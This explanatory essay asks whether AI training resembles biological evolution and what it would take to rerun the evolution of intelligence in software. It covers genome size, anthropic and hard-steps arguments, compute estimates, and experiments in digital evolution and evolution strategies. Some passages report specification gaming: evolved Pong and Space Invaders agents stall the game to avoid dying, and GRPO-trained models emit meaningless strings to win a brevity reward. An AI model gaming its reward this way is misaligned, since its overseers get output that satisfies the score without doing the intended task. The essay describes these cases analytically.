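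If two parents differ at 10,000 sites, and a child is equally likely to get the good or the bad version at each, the children average 5,000 good versions, with a standard deviation of 50, as in 10,000 coin tosses. The half with the most good versions average about 40 more. If only that half survives, one round of selection gains about 40 good versions, whereas a new beneficial mutation would gain one. The average share of good versions at each site rises only from 50 to 50.4 per cent, but this happens at all 10,000 sites at once. When the survivors breed with one another, recombination produces new variation for selection to act on.

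If 100 million sites in the human genome matter, √*G* is 10,000. Over 240,000 generations that would come to 2.4 billion good sites, far more than the 100 million available, so the size of the genome would become the limit long before time ran out. This is a best case, because real chromosomes pass on long blocks of genes together, genes affect one another, and many deaths are accidents. The true amount could lie almost anywhere between MacKay's two cases, so the one-bit figure doesn't prove that evolution made only a short story's worth of changes.

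### Why tokens are a different unit

Language models train on text measured in much larger numbers. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), an interview with a former OpenAI researcher, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses the example of Llama 3, a Meta model trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is some 60 million times 240,000, but this ratio is not a reliable measure of how much more information the model received than our ancestors did.

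Tokens are not directly comparable with bits of selection, because tokens measure what goes into the process and bits of selection measure how far the process can change its result. How much a model can learn from a token depends on how badly it predicts that token. If the model gives the correct token a probability *p*, the token carries −log₂ *p* bits. A token given a probability of one half carries one bit, one given 1 in 1,000 carries about ten, and one given 99 per cent carries about 0.01. The model therefore learns a lot from a sentence early in training and almost nothing from the same sentence on its hundredth appearance.

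Patel's own calculation is more useful. The weights of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 have room for about 0.07 bits per token of training text. At 16 bits per weight, they can hold at most 1.1 trillion bits, though the model may not use all of that space. That maximum is nearly five million times 240,000 bits.

Even this comparison unfairly favours the network. Training starts from random numbers, while selection in our lineage started from an ape that could already see, climb, learn and raise young. A bit can also have a much larger effect in DNA than in a network. Changing one letter of DNA can alter how long brain cells keep dividing and so add a great many neurons, whereas one bit in a language model slightly changes the strength of a single connection.

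### The genomic bottleneck

The human genome has about 3.1 billion bases, the chemical letters of DNA. Each base is one of four, which takes two bits to record, so the whole sequence takes up about 0.8 gigabytes. Patel's figure of three gigabytes is about the size of the sequence when each letter is stored as a full byte. The weights of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, about 180 times as much as the genome.

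Anthony Zador's *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019) estimates that the human brain has 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Identifying one neuron out of 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a complete list of the connections would take 3.7 million billion bits, even without recording how strong each connection is. That is about 600,000 times more than the genome can hold. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so the same kind of list would take roughly seven kilobytes and fit in its genome.

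Zador calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck. He argues that many animals can do difficult things almost from birth, so their brains must start with much useful wiring. The genome is too small to list every connection, so it must contain compact rules for growing them, such as a rule that cells of one type connect to nearby cells of another. Zador suggests that the limit may even help, because a short rule is less likely to fit the accidents of one generation's surroundings and more likely to work in the next.

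Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They gave every neuron in a network a label, a little like the genes that mark a cell's type. A second, much smaller network served as the genome. It took the labels of two neurons and produced the strength of the connection between them. The researchers then tested the larger network before it had any training of its own.

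The researchers compressed various standard kinds of network by several orders of magnitude, and before any learning, the best of these performed almost as well as fully trained networks. On harder problems, though not on simple ones, the compressed networks also adapted better to new tasks. This supports Zador's suggestion that a bottleneck can preserve what is generally useful and drop the rest. But the networks were small and the tasks, such as recognising objects in pictures, were narrow. The researchers also found the compressed rules by gradient descent, so the experiments don't show that mutation and selection would have found them.

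The arithmetic alone leaves open how much of the mind is inborn. Zador concludes that the genome must hold clever wiring rules, but one could equally conclude that most of the detail comes from learning. Both may be true, in proportions that differ between animals. For example, a zebra can run within minutes of birth, while a newborn human can't hold up its head.

The arithmetic does show an extra layer between evolution and behaviour. Gradient descent changes the connections that produce a network's behaviour, whereas selection changes a genome, which guides the growth of a brain, which then learns from its surroundings. Pope (2023) stresses in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that what a brain learns is lost when the animal dies, unless another animal has copied it. In a neural network, each step of training builds on the same set of weights.

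### What corresponds to evolution in AI?

The equations in *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) match the genotype to a network's trainable weights, and the phenotype (the organism's observable traits) to the activity of the network's neurons. This is mathematically reasonable, since natural selection adjusts genes as training adjusts weights. As a comparison of mechanisms, however, it leaves out how a brain grows and everything that happens in childhood.

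Zador also considers training closer to evolution than to an animal's learning. He suggests that supervised learning, which is training on examples with correct answers, might about as accurately be called "supervised evolution", because animals get most of what they need to survive from their genomes.

Andrej Karpathy, the researcher in Patel's interview, is more wary of comparisons with animals because evolution built a great deal into them, as in his example of the newborn zebra. AI companies train networks to imitate text that people have put on the internet, rather than running an evolutionary process. He calls the results "ghosts or spirits" and not animals.

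Karpathy still thinks pretraining plays a role similar to evolution's. It produces a model with built-in knowledge and ability, which reinforcement learning can then improve, much as evolution produces an animal that is ready to learn. He calls pretraining "crappy evolution", the version that is practical with today's technology. His claim is about the role of pretraining in building AI, so evidence that the two processes work differently does little to refute it.

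Patel objects that evolution doesn't really supply knowledge. The genome is too small to hold a brain's connections, so evolution must mostly have found a method of learning, which individuals then use to acquire knowledge. Pretraining, by contrast, fills the weights with facts. If so, evolution and pretraining differ in the respect that matters to Karpathy's argument.

Karpathy accepts part of this. He replies that pretraining does two separate things. It gives the network knowledge, and it develops internal procedures for solving problems. One of these procedures is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from examples in the prompt while the weights stay fixed. He thinks the knowledge may even hinder models, because they rely on it too heavily. He would like researchers to remove much of it and keep what he calls the "cognitive core", which would be closer to what a genome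 provides.

The reply answers the objection to much of the comparison. As gradient descent trained language models to predict text, it also produced a procedure for learning from the prompt that nobody had written, much as selection for offspring produced brains that learn. But the same weights hold both the knowledge and the procedures, and engineers can't yet separate them cleanly. The objection also applies better to humans than to zebras, since a foal's ability to run looks a lot like knowledge that evolution supplied.

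Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, compares evolution to the work of AI researchers. In a reply to *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a question on the forum LessWrong (CuriousApe11, 2023), he writes that evolution mostly designs an algorithm that learns within a lifetime, by searching over things such as the brain's layout and reward function. In AI, people do that work when they invent a new type of network or choose what to reward. His essay *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* makes the same comparison, with training corresponding to growing up.

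The small size of the genome supports Byrnes's view. Its 0.8 gigabytes must also hold the instructions for building a liver and an immune system, but a learning algorithm with its settings can fit into a short program. Byrnes acknowledges that others, including Steven Pinker, think learning within a lifetime matters less and evolution specified more of the mind directly. In-context learning is another difficulty for his view, because an automatic search found a way of learning that no engineer designed.

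A rough match between evolution and training is enough for Karpathy, who told Patel that he doesn't know how to run evolution and wants to build useful things. That is reasonable for an engineer, but anyone estimating how much computation human-level AI will take has to decide what corresponds to evolution, because the estimate depends on it. If pretraining takes the place of evolution, the natural comparison is between one training run and the whole history of animal life. If researchers take its place, a training run corresponds to a single childhood, and the history of life corresponds to decades of work by people who could see what they were trying to improve.

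## Could the evolution of intelligence be rerun on computers?

The most literal way to copy evolution would be to rerun it in software, with simulated animals in place of real ones. This could work only if evolution didn't need extraordinary luck to produce human intelligence, and if computers were fast enough to repeat the process. Whether evolution needed such luck also matters to people who don't want to copy it, because many of them treat its success as proof that AI is feasible.

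### The argument and its premises

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1976 that evolution's success in producing intelligence should give engineers "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". The philosopher David Chalmers later put the argument in two premises. The first is that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means. The second is that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

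In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish two arguments for the feasibility of AI based on the evolution of human intelligence. The first is that a blind process produced intelligence, so the problem can't be extremely hard, and engineers will probably solve it too, by whatever method. The second is that engineers could use an evolutionary algorithm, a computer search that varies candidate solutions, scores them and builds the next generation from the best. Given enough computing power, this search should also produce intelligence.

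Nobody in this debate disputes that evolution produced human intelligence, but the inference that engineers can do the same is weaker. Engineers can plan, use theory and abandon a bad design, and Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that people produced more readily than evolution has. But no engineer has built a machine that grows from a single cell and heals its own wounds, as animals do. Confidence in engineers therefore has to come from their record, and Shulman and Bostrom note that someone with enough of that confidence wouldn't need the argument from evolution.

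Both versions also assume that evolution could produce intelligence without extraordinary luck. Our own existence is doubtful evidence for this assumption.

### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Bats and dolphins navigate by sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live in a world without it, so finding it on Earth is evidence that it isn't extremely hard to evolve. Shulman argues that we can't reason the same way about intelligence. Even if only one living planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ever produced intelligent beings, those beings would find that intelligence had evolved on their planet. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

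How much this weakens the argument depends on how we should reason from our own existence. Suppose the universe contains 1,000 planets with life, and we start with two equally probable theories. On the easy theory, all 1,000 planets produce a civilisation of the same size, while on the hard theory only one does.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, we should reason as if we were a random pick from all the observers who exist. Both theories imply that every observer lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so our existence leaves the odds even. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that, because we exist, we should favour theories with more observers. The easy theory has 1,000 times as many, so its probability rises from 50 per cent to 99.9 per cent.

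Shulman illustrates the second approach with a radio show that flips a coin. On heads, the show calls one random number from the telephone directory, and on tails, it calls 100. Anyone whose phone rings should think tails much more likely. The dispute is over whether existing is like getting a call, since the directory lists many people who weren't called, but there is no list of people who never existed.

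The Self-Indication Assumption also has consequences that are hard to accept. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the scientific evidence favours the one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ theory by a trillion trillion to one. Someone who accepts the assumption should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the theory is false. The Self-Sampling Assumption avoids this, but its answer can change depending on who we choose to count as an observer. It also leaves open how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, so the details of Earth's history become important.

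### What crows and octopuses add

Clever animals that are only distantly related to us are better evidence of how easily intelligence evolves than our own ancestors are. A selection effect guarantees that we will find intelligence among our ancestors, but not in other branches of the tree of life.

Our last common ancestor with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses went on to evolve large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows separated from our lineage about 300 million years ago, and a captive crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolving such abilities from a primitive nervous system probably didn't take extraordinary luck.

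This evidence has two gaps. First, the worm-like ancestor may already have had some rare feature that later brains needed. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages, but all rely on proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. Second, no crow or octopus has reached human-level intelligence, and their brains may work in ways that can't be developed that far. It is also possible that they could easily evolve human-level intelligence, but that the first species to reach it prevents others from following by taking over their habitats or wiping them out.

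### The hard-steps model

The timing of our appearance is also evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may have only another billion years before the brightening Sun makes it uninhabitable. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter, who assumed Earth had longer left, pointed out that there is no obvious reason for intelligence to take about as long to evolve as a star lasts. If it usually evolved much faster, we should have appeared on a younger Earth. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer than a planet has, and that we live on one of the rare planets where it happened in time.

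In the economist Robin Hanson's model, evolution has to pass a few hard steps, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. Hanson compares these steps to locks that someone must pick by trial and error within an hour. If a lock would take a million years to open on average, and we look only at the attempts that succeed within the hour, the success is about equally likely to come in any minute. A lock that takes ten hours on average produces nearly the same pattern, so we can learn almost nothing about how hard a lock was from how long it took to open.

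We can estimate how many hard steps, or very unlikely evolutionary changes, led to humans, because such steps tend to be evenly spaced in time. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) gives the expected time of step *m* out of *n* as *m* × *t*ₕ/(*n* + 1), where *t*ₕ is the planet's habitable lifetime. If humans were the last step and arrived 80 per cent of the way through that lifetime, then *n*/(*n* + 1) is 0.8 and *n* is 4.

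On a planet that completes all *n* steps in time, the chance that they are all finished by that point is 0.8ⁿ. For seven steps this is 21 per cent, which is plausible. For 100 steps it is less than one in a billion. Under this model, it is therefore very unlikely that luck helped our ancestors at hundreds of separate points, but any one step could still have been arbitrarily improbable.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether there were any hard steps. They examine five popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking it improbable. But other lineages may have taken the same step and died out, or the first to take it may have prevented others from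 doing so. For example, biologists long thought that complex cells had captured photosynthetic bacteria and turned them into permanent working parts only once, more than a billion years ago. They later found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of it are known, so it could easily have died out without leaving a trace.

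Mills and colleagues attribute our late arrival to changes in the Earth. People need at least half of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere didn't reliably reach that level until about 400 million years ago, 91 per cent of the way through Earth's history. They present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, which they don't claim to have disproved.

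Watson accepts that the planet caused long delays but still thinks there were hard steps. If changes to the Earth took a total of 1.5 billion years, the expected time of the last step becomes (*n* × *t*ₕ + 1.5)/(*n* + 1). With a habitable lifetime (*t*ₕ) of 5.7 billion years, this is 4.3 billion years for two hard steps (*n* = 2) and 4.65 billion for three. The actual time is about 4.6 billion years, so he settles on two or three hard steps, including the appearance of humans. Telescopes may eventually help to decide the matter, because if oxygen-releasing photosynthesis was a hard step, other planets should almost never have atmospheres rich in oxygen made by living things.

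For AI, the location of the hard steps matters more than their number. Computers need neither oxygen nor complex cells, so engineers would face no obstacle even if both arose on Earth through extreme luck. An improbable step between apes and humans would be much more troubling. There was enough oxygen for humans for 400 million years before they appeared, so a lack of it can't explain why they took so long. Watson counts their arrival as a hard step partly for this reason. Mills and colleagues reply that other animals share most of the abilities behind human technology, and that humans may have driven their closest rivals extinct. Shulman and Bostrom infer from the model that there was probably at most one hard step in the six million years since our split from chimpanzees, but one would be enough to undermine the argument.

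### How much computation evolution used

Even if evolution needed no special luck, repeating it might take too much computing power. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that all the animals alive at any one time have about 10²⁵ neurons between them. They assume every insect has as many neurons as a fruit fly, which gives 10²⁴, and multiply by ten to allow for all other animals. Simulating one neuron for one second could take from about one operation, in models that lump many neurons together, to about ten billion in the most detailed models. They estimate that simulating a billion years of this neural activity in one year would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The lower figure looks too small, because simulating 10²⁵ neurons at one operation per second each, a billion times faster than real time, would take 10³⁴ operations per second.

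The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in a 2020 report that forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with effects as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. Her method, as Epoch AI, a research group, summarises it, treats computing power as a key bottleneck to progress. She used six biological comparisons, or anchors, to guess how much computation would be enough. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, list the inputs to the anchor based on evolution:

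- about 10²¹ animals alive at any one time
- 10⁴ operations per second for each, roughly what a nematode worm's nervous system performs
- 10¹⁶ seconds, or about a billion years, since the first neurons

Multiplying these figures gives 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra treated this as a soft upper limit because she assumed that methods designed by people are at least as efficient as natural selection. She gave it a weight of only 10 per cent in her forecast.

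The table compares estimates of the total number of operations. Shulman and Bostrom's range has been multiplied by the roughly 30 million seconds in a year.

| Source of estimate | What it measures | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | All neurons for a billion years | 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |
| Cotra | All nervous systems for a billion years | 10⁴¹ |
| Ege Erdil | Computation that Earth's energy supply allows | 10⁴⁵ |
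| Ahuja and Schmidt | The same, at the efficiency of a human body | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |
| The blogger meanderingmoose | Every atom in living things and their surroundings | 10⁶⁰ |

Cotra's figure of 10⁴¹ operations covers the animals' brains but not their environment. The forecaster Nuño Sempere suggested adding the computation for an environment like the video game *Minecraft*, which needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10¹¹ operations per second. Running it for a billion years would take only 5 × 10²⁷ operations, a negligible addition. But one such world couldn't hold 10²¹ animals. If each animal needed its own environment of that quality, the total would be 5 × 10⁴⁸ operations, or 50 million times the computation for the brains.

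A rerun could also need more computation if human intelligence evolved by luck. If most planets like Earth never produce intelligence, a faithful rerun would probably fail, and engineers would need many attempts. Ahuja and Schmidt report Erdil's estimate that this could multiply the computation required by up to a million. Erdil also suggests there might be no increase, because the abilities relevant to general intelligence may have appeared within the last ten million years, too quickly for a hard step to be a likely explanation.

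### How far away that is

The largest training run with a published estimate in 2025, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Cotra's figure is 2 × 10¹⁴ times larger. If the computation in the largest runs grew fivefold every year, it would reach Cotra's figure after log(2 × 10¹⁴)/log 5, or about 20 years, in the mid-2040s.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 look back at Cotra's forecast, gives a slower growth rate of 3.6 times a year. At that rate, the wait would be about 26 years. It adds that better algorithms make each operation about three times more useful every year. Counting both would cut the wait to 14 years, but the algorithmic improvements come from training neural networks and might do little for simulated evolution.

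These dates are not forecasts, because such growth can't continue for decades unless the price of computing falls enormously. Even if a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations cost only 100 million dollars, 10⁴¹ operations at the same price would cost more than 100 million times the world's annual economic output.

A rerun could take far less computation if it started later, such as at the split from chimpanzees. Simulating 100,000 hominins at a time, each with 10¹¹ neurons at 1,000 operations per second per neuron, for six million years (about 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds) would take around 2 × 10³³ operations. Fivefold annual growth in computation would reach that in about nine years. However, someone would first have to build a working simulation of an ape.

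### What engineers could skip

Engineers wouldn't have to repeat everything evolution did. Computers run on electricity, so engineers wouldn't need to evolve a metabolism. Much of natural selection went into contests between immune systems and parasites, and much of the rest into traits with no bearing on intelligence. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal, which a program could learn to avoid. And it often selects against intelligence because larger brains use more energy, while engineers could reward intelligence directly with a series of gradually harder tests.

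Whether a rerun is feasible depends almost entirely on the size of these savings, which nobody knows. Shulman and Bostrom think they would be large but can't say how large, and mention 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) as possibilities. Reducing Cotra's figure by 5 orders of magnitude leaves 10³⁶, which is still two billion times more than Grok 4 used. Reducing it by 25 leaves 10¹⁶, which a laptop could manage in hours.

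Engineers who simplified evolution to run it on a computer might remove something that mattered. Shulman and Bostrom expect an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning to work better than a copy of nature. That is plausible, but as long as biologists disagree about why larger brains were an advantage, a designer can't be sure what to leave out. A series of tests might also produce something good only at passing tests. Leaving out bodies could be a mistake too, because an animal's movements determine what it experiences and so what it can learn. Using robots in the real world would avoid simulating physics, but the process would have to run in real time, and important parts of it might take millions of years.

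### Success without a rerun

Language models have become very good at mathematics and coding without anyone repeating evolution. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take a person. Its measurements, cited by Astral Codex Ten, show that by 2026 models could do most tasks that take people seconds and some that take hours, and were close to doing tasks that take a full day. This progress came largely from bigger data centres and better algorithms. According to the article, no change of method since 2020 has been as fundamental as the one some of Cotra's critics expected.

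On one reading, this supports Moravec. Engineers have matched people at many demanding tasks using less than a hundred-trillionth of the computation in Cotra's estimate, so evolution must have been an extremely wasteful way to search. Whether intelligence was hard to evolve would then matter little in practice, because engineers have found a much more efficient method.

On the other reading, training a language model takes relatively little computation because the model learns from text that evolved minds wrote. That text contains proofs, working programs and explanations that people took thousands of years to accumulate. The 5 × 10²⁶ operations cover learning from the text but not the evolution of the minds that produced it, so the figure doesn't show that intelligence would be easy to produce from scratch.

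Both readings are right, but about different questions. Someone who wants a useful machine can take human-written text for granted, as engineers do electricity. But the success of language models is poor evidence that a search starting from nothing would find intelligence, and comparing the computation they use with evolution's greatly exaggerates how much more efficient engineers are. Their success also doesn't show how far the method can go on problems that no person has solved, where a system has no written answer to learn from and must rely on reasoning, experiment or automatic checks.

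## What have attempts to evolve intelligence in software produced?

Researchers have run small evolutionary processes on computers since the early 1960s, but nobody has tried to rerun evolution on the scale of those estimates. In the early experiments, programs competed for space in a computer's memory. Most recent work starts from a trained language model and uses variation and selection to adjust it, or to improve the programs it writes.

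### Programs that copy themselves

The ecologist Thomas Ray built a system called Tierra around 1990. He started with an 80-instruction program that did nothing but copy itself within a block of computer memory. Random errors altered some of the copies. When the memory filled up, the system deleted programs, mostly the oldest and the most faulty. Ray set no goal for the programs, so leaving copies was the only measure of success.

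In Tierra, shorter programs took less time to copy, so they spread. Some, only 45 instructions long, lost their copying code and ran a neighbour's instead, which made them parasites. Programs that resisted the parasites spread next, followed by programs that exploited them. Schmidgall and Hays (2021) note in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* that a single ancestor gave rise to tens of thousands of different programs. But they were all competing at copying, and one of the most efficient had 22 instructions.

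Avida, a later system, gives programs extra processor time for solving logic problems, so that they copy themselves sooner. *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used it to test how a complicated ability evolves. The programs had one logical instruction, NAND, which outputs 0 where both inputs are 1 and 1 everywhere else. The experiment rewarded nine functions that could be built from NAND. The hardest, EQU, marks the positions where two numbers agree and takes at least five NAND operations. A function that needed *n* operations made a program run 2ⁿ times faster, so the simplest doubled its speed and EQU multiplied it by 32.

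EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations, each with 3,600 programs. It evolved in none of 50 more populations in which only EQU earned a reward. Programs apparently had to evolve some of the simpler functions first, though no single one was essential. In the lineage that the researchers traced most closely, some mutations were harmful when they appeared, and one of these later proved necessary for EQU.

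The experiment is good evidence that complex abilities can evolve when simpler ones are already rewarded. But the researchers could choose suitable rewards because they knew what EQU is made of, and nobody has a comparable list of the components of human intelligence.

Schmidgall and Hays tried to evolve neural networks without rewards. They placed small networks in a row of 32 cells. At every time step, each network had some chance of putting a slightly altered copy of itself in an empty neighbouring cell, so networks that lived longer tended to leave more copies. In the simplest test, a network had to balance a pole on a cart and died if the pole tipped too far. The first 200 networks survived for about 100 time steps on average. After about 300 networks, one appeared that never let the pole fall, and its copies soon filled the row.

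Some evolved networks survived in ways nobody had planned. In a version of the video game Pong where losing a point meant death, one network held its paddle at a spot to which the computer opponent always returned the ball, so the game never ended. In Space Invaders, where clearing the screen also meant death, a network shot every alien except one and then dodged that alien's fire.

Schmidgall and Hays describe these results as intelligent behaviour without any reward or objective. However, they wrote the rules for when an agent died, and these worked much like a score. In one task, a robot arm had to keep touching targets to stay alive, and it evolved to whirl around and sweep through every possible target position. When the researchers made movement use energy, the arm evolved to reach slowly and precisely instead.

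### Why these worlds run out of new things

A process is open-ended if it can keep producing new and more complex things without a fixed end point. Life on Earth appears to be open-ended, but no digital world has shown anything comparable, and researchers disagree about why.

One likely cause is that these worlds offer few ways to survive and reproduce. An Avida program that performs all nine functions can gain an advantage only by copying itself more efficiently. In the pole-balancing world, evolution stopped once every cell held an immortal network, because no cell became free for a new one. On Earth, living things keep creating opportunities for each other, as trees do for birds and birds do for parasites. Tierra had some of this, but its programs could affect each other in only a few ways.

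Another possible cause is that new abilities interfere with old ones. In *Sooner than Expected*, Schmickl, Zahadat and Hamann (2016) looked for the simplest task that ordinary evolutionary methods can't solve. Their simulated agent had to climb a slope to a certain height, go back down to a certain depth, and repeat. Climbing and descending each evolve easily alone, and they built a small network by hand that did both. They then tried to evolve one using two types of network and several scoring rules, with 30 runs per combination, but every evolutionary approach they tried failed.

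Schmickl and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of modularity (separate parts for separate jobs). They predict that any evolutionary method will fail at this task unless it encourages modules and protects parts that already work. This conclusion is bold because it is based on only two kinds of small network.

The worlds may also have been too small. Schmidgall and Hays's slowest experiment took about a day on one processor core. At ten billion operations per second, that is about 10¹⁵ operations, compared with 10⁴¹ in Cotra's estimate for evolution. The failure of small worlds is therefore weak evidence that a very large one would also fail.

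### Selecting for novelty

The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley thought that the score was often the obstacle. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The obvious score was how close the robot got to the goal. But some dead ends lay close to the goal, and a robot had to move away from the goal before it could get there. Selecting for closeness therefore filled the population with robots stuck in dead ends.

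Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal. It records where each robot finishes and compares this with where other robots finished, both in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones. A robot's novelty is its average distance from the *k* nearest of these points:

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ)/*k*

If *k* is 3 and the distances are 2, 4 and 6, the robot scores 4. The most novel robots reproduce, and the algorithm adds robots that score above a threshold to the archive. Robots that reach the same place again then score low, so the population spreads through the maze.

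Novelty search solved the harder of two mazes in 39 of 40 runs. Choosing parents at random solved it in 4. Selecting them by closeness to the goal, a misleading score in this maze, did no better, solving it in 3.

Novelty search worked partly because the maze was enclosed. When Lehman and Stanley opened it to the outside, robots could score well for novelty by wandering off in new directions, and the search nearly always failed. People also chose what counted as novel. A robot's finishing position is a sensible measure in a maze, but it is much less clear what to measure in a search for intelligence.

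### How learning can guide evolution

Sometimes a score gives no guidance until the whole solution is in place. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated this case in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). Each of their organisms had 20 possible connections in its brain, and only one of about a million combinations of settings was useful. An organism with 19 correct settings did no better than one with none. Without learning, a population of 1,000 would need around 1,000 generations to try a million combinations, and mating would probably break up the right one soon after it appeared.

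Hinton and Nowlan therefore let organisms learn some of their connections. Each gene made a connection correct, made it wrong or left it open, with starting probabilities of 25, 25 and 50 per cent. During its life, an organism could make up to 1,000 random guesses at its open connections, and it stopped when it found the right combination. Its fitness was 1 + 19*n*/1000, where *n* was the number of guesses it had left. An organism born with every connection correct had a fitness of 20, one that succeeded on its 500th guess had 10.5, and one that never succeeded had 1.

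An organism with a wrong setting could never succeed. The chance of having no wrong settings was 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent, which gives about three suitable organisms in a population of 1,000. These had 13 open connections on average, which meant about 8,000 possible combinations, so a typical one had about a one-in-nine chance of finding the right combination in 1,000 guesses. Some had fewer open connections and therefore a better chance, which brought the probability of at least one successful learner in the first generation to about 40 per cent.

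Successful learners had more offspring, and offspring that inherited more of the correct settings succeeded sooner. Learning thus let selection favor organisms born with only some of the correct settings, when previously only a complete set had given any advantage. This is the Baldwin effect, though the solution became only partly inborn. Wrong settings almost disappeared within a few dozen generations, but many connections remained open. An organism with two open connections needed only about four guesses and had a fitness of about 19.9, so it had little to gain from being born with them set.

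The simulation makes learning unusually easy, because an organism recognizes the right answer as soon as it finds it. It also discards what each organism learned when that organism dies, which software doesn't have to do. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Cheng and Jin, 2023) describes population-based training, in which many networks learn at once with different settings, such as the size of each training step. The method periodically compares two networks, copies the better one's weights and settings to the worse one, and then changes the copied settings slightly at random. Researchers have used it to train systems that play video games and Go.

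### Tuning language models with evolution strategies

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied evolution strategies to all the weights of existing language models with up to eight billion parameters, using only 30 altered copies in each round. The main test was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. A human-written program checked the answers.

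The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved by three of the seven models, with two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, for comparison.

| Model | Before tuning | PPO | GRPO (better of two versions) | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

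When the researchers also rewarded models for short answers, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced brief strings of meaningless symbols, but those trained with evolution strategies did not. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because their method looks for a region of weights that scores well on average, and a trick that works for one model usually works for few others with similar weights. The explanation is plausible, but one simple task is little evidence for it.

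Making separate random changes for every copy of a model takes a lot of memory and time. A 4,096-by-4,096 grid of weights needs nearly 17 million random numbers per copy. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called EGGROLL, which fills the grid using only 8,192 random numbers by multiplying a column of 4,096 by a row of 4,096. Copies can then share most of their computation, and the researchers report a hundredfold increase in speed for billion-parameter models with large populations. EGGROLL raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on a 2024 American school mathematics competition from 13 to 30 per cent after 12 hours of training on 32 chips. On a different competition, the score rose only from 11 to 13 per cent.

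Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that in a simplified model this shortcut makes the estimated slope only 0.098 per cent more variable for a grid of that width. They also test each random change once, instead of testing it twice in opposite directions. Given the same amount of time, their version did better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 comparisons and significantly worse in none.

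Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch, using up to 1,048,576 altered copies of it at each step. It predicted text slightly better than a network of similar size trained by gradient descent, with an error of 3.40 bits per byte compared with 3.58. But training it took about 180 times as much chip time, and the comparison network was trained with a simpler algorithm than most language models. The experiment is still useful because the evolved model used only whole numbers and had no slope for gradient descent to follow.

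### Why thirty copies are enough

With seven billion parameters and 30 copies, most of each step goes in irrelevant directions, as Dailey and colleagues calculated. But a sideways movement does harm only if the score falls in that direction. If measurement noise is small, their model gives the expected improvement from one step as approximately

α‖g‖ − α²tr(Q)/2*N*

where α is the length of the useful part of the step, ‖g‖ is the steepness of the slope, *N* is the number of copies, and tr(Q) adds up how sharply the score curves downwards in every direction. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula. It matters only if extra parameters add curvature.

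Suppose the slope is 1, α is 0.01, and the score curves in only 1,000 directions, with a curvature of 1 in each. The gain is 0.01, and with 30 copies the penalty is about 0.0017, so the model improves. With four copies the penalty would be 0.0125, and the step would make the model worse. Using 1,000 copies would remove nearly all of the penalty but raise the net improvement only from 0.0083 to just under 0.01. If the score curved this sharply in all seven billion directions, the penalty with 30 copies would be more than 11,000.

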